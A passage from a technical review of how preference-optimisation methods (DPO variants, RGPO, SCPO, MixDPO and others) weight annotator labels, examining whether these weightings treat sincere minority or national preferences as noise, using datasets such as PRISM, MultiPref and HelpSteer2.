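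Cho, Ahn and Yun checked how the method sorts pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compare each pair, by applying an already trained model to it. The average share assigned to the tied category was 0.081 for 4,413 unanimous pairs, 0.090 for 4,774 pairs on which annotators diverged, and 0.100 for 1,274 pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small. Even for the divided pairs, about 91% went to the clean and flipped categories. The check covered only sorting, so it does not show whether a model trained on those pairs would still reflect what the dissenting annotators wanted.

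PORT compares the two responses fragment by fragment. It ranks every fragment in the batch by the probability the model gives it, as a percentile between 0 and 1, and weights each position by

1.5 · exp(−0.3 × (rank of rejected fragment − rank of preferred fragment))

The weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so no position loses its influence entirely. Positions count for less where the rejected text is more typical of the model than the preferred text. The preferences of someone who likes unusual prose would therefore tend to count for less throughout a response.

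Zhu and colleagues trained models on the Anthropic dialogues with 40% of labels reversed at random. A separate model rated 53% of answers safe for PORT, 48% for Dr.DPO and 38% for DPO. They also tested noise that makes errors more likely when the two responses are close in quality. An annotator picks the better response with probability sigmoid(alpha × lead), where the lead is the difference between the responses' true scores. With alpha at 0.5 and a lead of 2, the annotator is right 73% of the time. In this test, 49% of answers were rated safe for PORT and again 38% for DPO.

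Errors on close calls are more realistic than uniform errors. But both tests assume a single true score for each response, so every label favouring the lower-scoring response is wrong by definition. A sincere 70/30 split among annotators would look the same as a close call that 30% of them got wrong.

Zhu and colleagues' own analysis also suggests caution early in training. For uniform errors, their condition for reducing weights to help is that the error rate exceeds the average probability the model implies for the wrong labels. That probability starts at 50%, so if the error rate is lower than that, reducing weights at the start removes more good information than bad. The condition can hold only after the model has learned most of the pairs.

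### Data that could separate error from dissent

Repeated judgments from identifiable annotators could help explain why a pair is hard, and could also supply the missing equation. If slips are independent, a person who sees the same pair twice contradicts their first label with probability 2 × eps × (1 − eps), whichever response they prefer. The table shows what each explanation of the 70/30 split predicts for repeated and for similar pairs, assuming a person's preference carries over from one pair to the next.

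| Explanation | People who contradict themselves on a repeated pair | People who side with the minority on two similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, 30% error rate | 42% | 9% |
| 75% prefer A, 10% error rate | 18% | 21% |
| 70% prefer A, no errors | 0% | 30% |

The differences are large enough for a few hundred repeated comparisons to distinguish the three. But people may remember their first answer, and someone with no real preference may contradict themselves without making a mistake. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake twice, so the mistake will look like a sincere judgment.

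Collecting labels from several annotators on the same pair can show that they split 18 to 7, but not why. Researchers can learn more if the dataset records who gave each label, which the standard training record does not. They can then check whether the same seven people side together on other pairs. Some methods use this information to score each annotator's reliability, but a score based on agreement with others would again count dissent as error.

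Asking annotators for a short reason can catch mistakes that repeating the comparison misses. Someone who chooses the right-hand image and writes that the left one is sharper has probably clicked the wrong button. Someone who explains that they chose the longer answer because the task was to find the most detailed one may have misread the instructions. A reason that names something the annotator likes about the chosen response is evidence of a sincere preference, though people sometimes invent reasons afterwards.

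Developers would not need this information for every pair. They could estimate eps from a sample and use that estimate in robust DPO instead of the assumed rate. If repeated labels showed an error rate of 10%, the corrected target would be 75% instead of 100%, and the remaining quarter of annotators would still affect where training stops.

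## Weighting by confidence and agreement

A developer can also base weights on information from the annotators, by asking how strongly they prefer one response over the other or by comparing their labels to decide whom to trust. Unlike the margin, this information comes from people, so it could raise the weight of a sincere minority judgment as well as lower it. The effect depends on how annotators use rating scales and on what the developer counts as reliable.

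### Stated strength

When Meta trained the reward models described in *Llama 2* (2023), annotators also rated how much better their chosen response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta turned each rating into a number m, larger for stronger preferences, and used the loss

−log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) − m)

where A is the preferred response and r is the reward model's score. The pair weight is sigmoid(m − lead), where the lead is r(A) − r(B), so a pair with a large m keeps most of its weight until A is well ahead. The extra term made the helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs that annotators considered clearly different, but it also pushed scores towards two extremes. Meta removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements with scale, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). (*Secrets of RLHF in Large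 Language Models Part II* (2024) uses a similar term but infers the strength from the data.)

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

−m · log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They call this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss and compare it with repeating the strongly preferred pairs. The table gives the pair weights for both losses, using the same values of m.

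| Loss | Label | Lead 0 | Lead 2 | Lead 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin term | Slightly better | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin term | Much better | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Scaled | Much better | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Under the scaled loss, a "much better" label always weighs three times as much as a "slightly better" one with the same lead. With the margin term, it weighs 1.3 times as much when the lead is zero and more than five times as much once the lead reaches 4.

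Wang and colleagues used each loss to train Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs, first as a reward model and then as a policy with the matching version of DPO. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Loss | RewardBench | RewardBench, starting from a model trained on ratings | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
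| Margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The scaled loss improved the reward model by about one point. After DPO, its advantage was at most 0.6 points, well within the margin of error, so these results don't show that weighting by stated preference strength improves the policy.

Wang and colleagues also removed most of the disagreement before training. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three most similar judgments, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if those three judgments were more than two points apart, or if the average rounded to zero. If three annotators call A much better and two call B much better, this procedure discards the two judgments for B and gives the pair the maximum weight. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B slightly better, it drops the pair, although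 opinion is less evenly split than in the first case.

Weighting comparisons by how strongly people say they prefer a response can help a minority with strong feelings. In Shirali and colleagues' example of a response that offends 10% of people, the scaled loss would cut that response's share from 92% to 21% if the offended people rated their preferred response "much better" and everyone else rated theirs "slightly better".

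### Differences in scale use

That benefit depends on "much better" meaning the same thing to everyone. Suppose two annotators disagree about a pair and feel equally strongly. One often uses the ends of the scale and calls A much better, while the other avoids them and calls B slightly better. With equal weights, the margin would stay at zero. Under the scaled loss, the pulls balance when

3 × sigmoid(−z) = sigmoid(z)

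which gives z = ln 3, or about 1.1. At beta = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 3^10, or about 59,000. With the margin term, z settles at 1 and the factor is about 22,000. Either way, if the reference policy favoured neither response, the trained policy would almost always give A, only because one annotator chose stronger words.

Surveys show that groups use rating scales differently. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese respondents rated every proposal for regulating AI higher on a seven-point scale than respondents in other countries did. The paper attributes this mainly to response style, which it avoids by relying on forced choices between proposals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares European survey respondents with an imaginary model that always picks the middle of the scale. Some socio-demographic groups were further from this model than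 others, meaning they gave more extreme answers.

Evidence from ratings of AI responses is less clear. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on five qualities. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two countries on any quality. Black participants were more likely than white participants to agree that a response was sensitive or emotionally aware, but not significantly more likely to agree that it was toxic, stereotyped or helpful. A general habit of agreeing would have affected all five ratings. But this analysis merged the five-point scale into three categories, so it could not detect a habit of choosing the end points.

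Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied how people used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images. For each demographic group, they checked whether a higher score made it more likely that trained raters following written guidelines had judged the image unsafe. This relationship was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When the reference was the rest of the crowd instead of the trained raters, Black raters' scores fitted worst. A developer who weighted groups by how well their scores tracked severity would therefore penalise different groups depending on whose judgment defined severity. Mishra and colleagues say their measures are not meant for excluding groups.

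None of these studies measured how groups use labels such as "much better" when comparing two responses, so the size of the problem in preference data is unknown.

Researchers can correct for differences in how people use a rating scale by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings, as *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) does with 36 ratings per participant. A developer could similarly divide an annotator's stated strengths by that annotator's average strength. This would restore equal weights for the two annotators in the example if each used a single word throughout. But it would also remove the extra weight of someone who feels strongly about every pair, because the developer cannot tell strong feelings from strong language using the ratings alone.

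### From agreement to a weight

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue that a three-to-two vote should influence a model's training less than a unanimous one. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels instead of asking annotators about themselves.

RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, which is A, B or a tie. It alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. One estimates the true preferences from everyone's labels, relying more on annotators whose labels have matched earlier estimates. The other calculates how often each annotator gives each label when the estimated truth is A, B or a tie. An annotator's reliability is then the average of their rates of choosing A when the estimate is A, B when it is B, and a tie when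 it is a tie.

The method then drops every pair it considers a tie and replaces all the labels on each remaining pair with the estimated preference. To set the weight, it adds up the reliability scores of the annotators who chose each response. If P is the share of the total behind A, then

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂ (1 − P)

factor = (tanh(s) + 1) / 2

The value of s is 1 when all annotators agree and 0 when the two sides have equal total reliability. The factor multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a factor of 0.88 and a pair split three to two gets 0.51, so the unanimous pair counts only 1.7 times as much.

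Replacing the labels has a larger effect than this mild weighting. If equally reliable annotators split 70/30 in favour of A, RGPO trains on a single label for A with a factor of 0.56. Because no label for B stops the margin from growing, the lower factor slows the policy's move towards A but doesn't change where it ends.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators in MultiPref and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The table compares RGPO with DPO trained on labels from an equally weighted vote.

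| Data | Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, RGPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

RGPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gains came with SimPO, which uses no reference policy. Ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 had made both models worse on both benchmarks.

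Most of the benefit for Llama on MultiPref came from the new labels and the dropped ties, which together raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.6% to 37.5%. The weights alone raised it to 35.8%. Huang and colleagues also tried using s itself as the factor, which gives evenly split pairs no weight. The score was 35.5%, lower than with the new labels and no weights. They attribute this to a weaker training signal, since smaller weights reduce the size of every update. The experiments therefore provide little support for heavily penalising disputed pairs. The experiments also don't show how RGPO compares with training on every annotator's label, because the equal vote had already discarded minority labels.

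Stated confidence helped less than estimated reliability. MultiPref's annotators marked how sure they were of each label, and removing those marked as unsure or as guesses raised the AlpacaEval score only to 36.1%. Few labels were removed, because annotators were absolutely or fairly confident in 96% of them.

### Agreement with others or with oneself

RGPO combines annotators' labels into an estimated preference and rates annotators as reliable if they agree with it. The method therefore penalises dissent whether or not it is mistaken. Huang and colleagues say that the estimated preference is not meant to force a single correct answer, but the reliability score still uses it as one.

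Suppose one annotator shares every consensus preference but clicks the wrong response 30% of the time. This annotator agrees with the consensus on 70% of pairs but makes the same choice on repeated pairs only 58% of the time. A careful annotator with uncommon tastes might agree with the consensus on 40% of pairs but nearly always repeat the same choice. RGPO would give the careless annotator more weight, even though the careful one would score higher on a test of self-consistency.

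The estimation step can reverse the labels of an annotator who usually opposes the consensus, rather than just giving that person a low score. If the annotator chooses B more often when the estimated truth is A than when it is B, their label for B is treated as evidence for A. This makes sense for someone who has confused the two buttons, but it counts a sincere dissenter's judgments in favour of the option they rejected.

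The HelpSteer2 results raise a further doubt because the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list, from first to sixth, to stand in for a person. The gap between the two responses' ratings was consistently wider in some positions than in others, possibly because people used the scale differently. But different people may have filled the same position on different pairs, so the scores do not show who was reliable.

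Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested annotators' self-consistency by counting how often one person gave identical or similar material ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of the pairs they checked in PRISM, an international dataset of conversations with language models, and in 36% of those in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

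Weighting annotators by self-consistency does not penalise dissent as such, but in PluriHarms it would make the combined judgment stricter, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

It is unclear whether stricter annotators judge more carefully. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between strictness and consistency may partly reflect the limits of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so such weights are less likely to simply favour one demographic group. No one has yet tested whether they would improve a reward model.

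The theory of weighting voters by competence gives a reason to trust some people more than others, but it needs a measure of competence that doesn't assume the majority is right. Showing people the same pair more than once provides such a measure for carelessness, but not for taste.

### Rules for handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning conflicting ratings into training data. About three participants rated each of 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, to be less toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change from before DPO.

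| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it suppresses minority perspectives. How they handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's, while the scores for keeping every rating and for majority voting differed by 0.084.

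The amount of data may explain part of the result. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so the unanimous rule left very little to train on, while keeping every rating provided about three per response. But averaging did nearly as well with one value per response, even though it discards the disagreement. Three raters choosing among five options may all choose differently, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This would explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Averaging reduces the effect of chance because it uses all three ratings.

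The experiment is therefore good evidence against discarding ratings, but it provides little evidence about minorities, because most people presumably want less toxic answers and nobody asked the outvoted raters which model they preferred. It does support collecting more than a yes or no, since toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242 when Ali and colleagues reduced the same ratings to two categories.

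Majority voting can also hide the fact that several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts. Three people judged each prompt's three responses separately. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. The paper argues that such responses can reflect different but valid perspectives. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that different cultural perspectives are the reason.

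*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines majority voting in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The results come from classifiers trained to sort posts into these categories, so they do not directly concern preference-trained models.

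In most of these disputes, the annotators seem to have noticed the same things and judged them differently, rather than misread the post. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that supported their labels. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

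Muhumuza and colleagues compared three ways of training the classifier. The first used the majority label, and the second used the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The third learned separate predictions for 106 annotators and averaged them.

| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
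| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate annotators | 83% | 55% | 50% |

They conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that developers must change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because they count only one label per post as correct, so a classifier that gave a dissenting annotator's answer would be marked wrong. The confidence figures are more informative, since they show that training on majority labels made the classifier more confident on posts where annotators had disagreed.

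Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. The scale would record how harmful each annotator considered a post, but developers would have to work out whether a 4 from one person meant the same as a 4 from another.

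## Effects on national and demographic groups in PRISM

Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM records who gave each label, so researchers can check whose judgments a pair weight favours. Two 2026 studies trained models on PRISM with new pair weights, then measured how well the models fitted the labels from particular countries or demographic groups. Both methods give less weight to pairs that a model ranks badly wrong. One method is meant to restrain unusual national preferences, while the other, according to its study, preserves the preferences of small groups.

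### What PRISM records

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies per turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Researchers turn the ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated of two replies as preferred.

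Every rating is linked to an anonymous ID and a profile that includes age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country. Researchers can therefore add up the weight of a group's labels, remove those labels, or test a trained model on them. Some of the participants' conversations were about their values or about topics that divide their communities, and the choice of weights should matter most for these conversations.

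All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same pair of responses, and differences between countries may partly reflect what people there asked about. Some prompts did overlap. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed within such groups of similar prompts.

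PRISM also showed how an average can hide a loss to a minority. It repeatedly had 100 people from the representative US sample choose their favourite model, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. When all 100 choosers were white, the sample as a whole did slightly better than when the choosers were representative, but non-white participants did worse.

### Discounting labels that a global model contradicts

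In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method, SCPO, starts from a "global" reward model that others trained on broad preference data, and uses that model's scores to weight each national label.

Let g be the global model's score for the reply the participant preferred, minus its score for the rejected one. SCPO multiplies the pair's loss by

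factor = min(exp(g/t), 1)

where t is a temperature, normally 1. A label that the global model agrees with keeps its full weight, and other labels lose weight as the disagreement grows.

One Canadian participant asked whether Nietzsche's beliefs were wrong, and rated a reply that declined to judge at 92 and one that described the debate about his work at 52. The global model scored these replies −0.89 and 0.51, so g is −1.40 and the factor is e^−1.4, or about 0.25. In ordinary reward-model training, this pair would start with a weight of 0.80, because the model misranks it. SCPO reduces that weight to 0.20, the same as ordinary training would initially give a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1.40.

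The factor also changes where training ends. If 70% of a country's people prefer A to B and the global model favours B by 1.40, each label for A counts a quarter as much as a label for B. With t = 1 and freely adjustable scores, the pulls balance when A's lead is

ln(0.7/0.3) − 1.40 = −0.55

The trained model would then imply that only 37% of the country prefers A. In general, SCPO's weighting adds the global model's lead to the lead that the country's own labels would produce, so a confident global model can outweigh a national majority.

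SCPO can also filter the labels, keeping only those to which the global model gives a probability below a threshold, 0.5 by default. At 0.5, this removes every label that matches the global model's prediction. Used alone, filtering therefore trains the new model to predict the opposite of the global one, even on pairs where most people in the country agree with the global model's prediction.

### Accuracy on all pairs and on distinctive pairs

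Oh and colleagues held out 15% of each country's participants for testing. They measured accuracy on all of these participants' pairs and on the "true country-specific" pairs, meaning those that the global model ranks in the opposite order to the label. These are the distinctive pairs in the table, which gives averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the global model's accuracy determines the share of distinctive pairs in each country.

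| Training on the country's labels | All pairs | Distinctive pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal factors | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Extra weight for labels the global model contradicts | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% |
| Weighting and filtering, default settings | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
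| Weighting and filtering, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Weighting alone lowered overall accuracy by one point but lowered accuracy on distinctive pairs by a third. Overall accuracy (first column) fell so little because the model became better at pairs on which the country and the global model agree. Filtering alone had the opposite effect and made the model worse than chance overall.

The tuned combination, which raises the threshold to 0.7 and sets t to 1.1, did slightly better than equal factors on both kinds of pair. The higher threshold keeps some labels that mildly match the global model. The two parts of the method probably offset each other, because weighting favours labels that match the global model and filtering removes the ones that match it most strongly. When both used the weights, filtering this way gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, against 60.3% for dropping the same number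 of labels at random.

However, 0.7 and 1.1 scored highest when Oh and colleagues tried a range of values on their evaluation pairs, which may inflate the gain. The results for single countries are also uncertain. The largest improvement over equal factors was in Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7% with the default combination. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about eight pairs, probably from a few people.

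With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, the choice of weights made little difference. The global model scored 62.6%, equal factors 62.9%, weighting alone 63.0% and the tuned combination 61.8%. Filtering alone again did badly, at 39.1%.

Accuracy in the low sixties is typical for PRISM. *PEBS* (2026), which studies differences between raters, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from 1,113 participants and reached 64.0% accuracy on people it had not seen. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable for any model, because people's own judgments are not fully consistent. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants and asked them to both rate and rank four conversations. A person's ratings and ranking put roughly 79% of pairs in the same order.

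Oh and colleagues also compared their reward models with GlobalOpinionQA's survey answers for four countries. On a scale where 100 means identical distributions, SCPO averaged 89.7 and the global model 83.0. However, they chose countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM. They also gave no score for a model trained with equal factors, so the improvement may come from training on national labels rather than from the weights.

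### Whether distinctive pairs show national preferences

Oh and colleagues warn that a higher score on distinctive pairs is "not necessarily better". They argue that a model that does well on these pairs but badly overall may have become skewed towards extreme or biased opinions, so they treat the lower score under weighting as a sign of balance. They also say that the global model is a reference point, not a standard of correctness, and that these pairs should not be taken to capture a country's authentic values.

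Some of their examples support the caution. One of the most divergent pairs included an answer about slicing a cheesecake that trailed off into computer code, which a model gains nothing from learning to prefer. Other examples are harder to dismiss. When one user asked what the model disliked about the National party, the model called it "a party for white middle aged men and women". Oh and colleagues class this as an unwarranted opinion, although the user had asked for an opinion.

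The global model can also be plainly wrong. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. They preferred a reply that answered the question to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the model were the user. The global model favoured the second reply by 6.25 points, so SCPO would give this label a factor of 0.002, even though the label is sound and the preference isn't especially Canadian.

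Other distinctive pairs are close to ties. A Chilean participant scored two replies about cheating in exams 94 and 93, so the first is labelled as preferred. The distinctive set therefore mixes national tastes with near-ties, slips and the global model's mistakes. A fall from 27.4% to 18.2% means that weighting made the new model agree more with the global one, but it does not show how much of the loss was national preference. Asking people in other countries to judge the same pairs would help identify the global model's mistakes, because those people should reject them too.

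### Making beta a random variable

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) observe in *MixDPO* that people differ in how strongly they hold their preferences, whereas DPO uses one beta for every label. A large beta means that a small difference between responses settles the choice, while a small one means that people choose almost at random. MixDPO replaces the fixed beta with a probability distribution learned along with the policy. It uses no information about who gave a label and, unlike worst-group training, does not single out any group for more weight.

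Let d be the margin before multiplication by beta, let b be a random draw of beta, and let E stand for the average over draws. The loss is

f(d) = −log E[sigmoid(b · d)]

The slope of sigmoid(b · d) is b · sigmoid(b · d) · sigmoid(−b · d), so the chain rule gives

pair weight = E[b · sigmoid(b · d) · sigmoid(−b · d)] / E[sigmoid(b · d)]

If b always equals beta, this reduces to beta · sigmoid(−beta · d), which is DPO's weight per unit of d. Otherwise it is an average of DPO's weights for different values of b, in which each value counts in proportion to the probability it gives the observed label. When the policy has moved far against a label, large values of b give that label almost no probability, so small values dominate the average and the label is in effect treated as a weakly held preference.

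The table compares DPO at beta = 0.1 with one version of MixDPO at its starting point, a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 16.7. This skewed distribution over positive numbers has an average of about 0.12.

| Loss | d = −100 | d = −20 | d = 0 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.000005 |
| MixDPO (Gamma) | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

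Unlike DPO's weight, MixDPO's peaks at a d of about −5 and then falls as d becomes more negative, eventually in proportion to 1/|d|. The decline is gradual enough that a pair at d = −20 still has more than five times the weight of a pair at d = 20. For pairs that the policy has already learned very well, such as those at d = 100, MixDPO's weight is tiny but still about 60 times DPO's.

Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO automatically reduces the weight of "ambiguous or weakly expressed preferences" and preserves strong ones. But the formula's only information about a pair is its margin, so it cannot measure how strongly the person who labelled it felt. If someone feels strongly about a judgment that most people reject, and the policy has learned the majority's view, MixDPO will treat that judgment as weak.

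MixDPO still takes some account of minorities. When 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, both sides' weights shrink as the margin grows, but their pulls still balance where the implied probability of A is 70%. With the starting distribution, training would multiply the odds of A by about 2,500, compared with 4,800 for DPO at beta = 0.1. The shrinking weights matter more when the same parameters serve many prompts. If the model badly misranks the pairs a group labelled, those labels pull less on the shared parameters than they would under DPO, while other people's labels on similar prompts may pull the opposite way.

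### Micro and macro averages

Imai and colleagues report each model's average margin as a micro average, which counts every comparison equally, and a macro average, which counts every group equally. Suppose 400 comparisons come from graduates and have an average margin of 10, while 25 come from people who did not finish school and have an average margin of −5. The micro average is 9.1 and the macro average is 2.5. The micro average describes a typical comparison, but it is easier to see from the macro average that one group is doing badly.

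They trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, with one pass over about 55,000 comparisons. Besides PRISM, they used the Anthropic dialogues and the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments on value-laden questions from several cultures. They tested each model on 425 random examples from each dataset. Their margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, without subtracting the same difference under the reference policy. The reference term would cancel out anyway when they compare two models trained from the same starting point.

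With ordinary DPO on Llama, education groups that supplied fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins than either average, in both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM with Pythia, MixDPO raised both averages above DPO's, with gains across age, gender, education and employment groups and all three types of conversation. Imai and colleagues conclude that MixDPO preserves group preferences better without harming the average.

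The higher averages could also arise because MixDPO keeps pushing well-learned pairs further apart, which can raise a group's average margin without correcting any misranked pair. If the margins of nine of a group's ten pairs rise from 20 to 30 and the tenth falls from −20 to −60, the group's average rises from 16 to 21. Reporting the share of each group's pairs that the policy ranks correctly would show whether the ranking had improved. The test sets are also small for comparing groups, since a group that supplied 2% of the comparisons would have only eight or nine examples.

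Imai and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the win rates, including those for a second version of MixDPO that uses a log-normal distribution.

| Data | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
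| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gains on PRISM with Pythia were statistically significant. But the paper's appendix gives different figures for what appear to be the same settings, with DPO at 58.7% and the Gamma version at 64.0%, which cuts the lead from 11.2 points to 5.3. Imai and colleagues expected MixDPO to behave like DPO where preferences are uniform. The spread of beta did narrow on the Anthropic dialogues, but the Gamma version still did much worse than DPO there.

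The spread of beta stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment. This has been interpreted as a measure of how much people differ in preference strength, but it could also reflect careless labels, because a label given almost at random looks the same as a very weak preference.

### Protecting a group or suppressing its unusual labels

MixDPO claims to preserve group preferences, yet SCPO uses a weight that shrinks on misranked pairs to restrain unusual preferences, and Adaptive-DPO uses one to suppress minority labels. All three descriptions can be true if most of a group's labels agree with everyone else's. A shrinking weight can then help the model learn the shared preferences more firmly, which raises the group's average, while the model loses the group's distinctive preferences. SCPO's weighting did something similar, raising accuracy on the shared pairs from 87% to 92% and lowering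 it on the distinctive ones. MixDPO may have done the same, but the reported group averages cannot confirm it.

SCPO fixes each factor before training, using another model's scores, whereas MixDPO starts with equal weights and lowers a label's weight only after the policy has shifted substantially toward the opposite preference. If a group's labels are numerous and consistent enough for the policy to learn them early, MixDPO may never reduce their weight much.

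Testing two hybrid losses could show whether the fade is responsible for MixDPO's group results. One would use MixDPO's weight for misranked pairs and DPO's for the rest, and the other would do the reverse. In each loss, the two weights would be scaled to be equal at a margin of zero. If group margins rose only with the second loss, the improvement would come from the extra weight on well-learned pairs.

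Researchers would also need to identify a group's distinctive labels without relying on a model's errors. That requires several people from each group to judge the same pairs, and some of them to judge a pair twice. PRISM contains a few repeated ratings by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. They judged that 25 of these involved replies that gave no basis for a stable preference, and that only one reflected a real view that was still forming. Reducing the weight of the distinctive labels would do little harm if they were mostly unstable like these, but it would remove a real group preference if people repeated them and others in their group agreed.

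### From scores to written answers

Oh and colleagues trained reward models but no policies, and the group results for MixDPO are based on replies that other models wrote. Neither set of results shows what a trained model would write for a Chilean or for someone who left school early, because a policy can rank two existing replies correctly and still write something unlike either.

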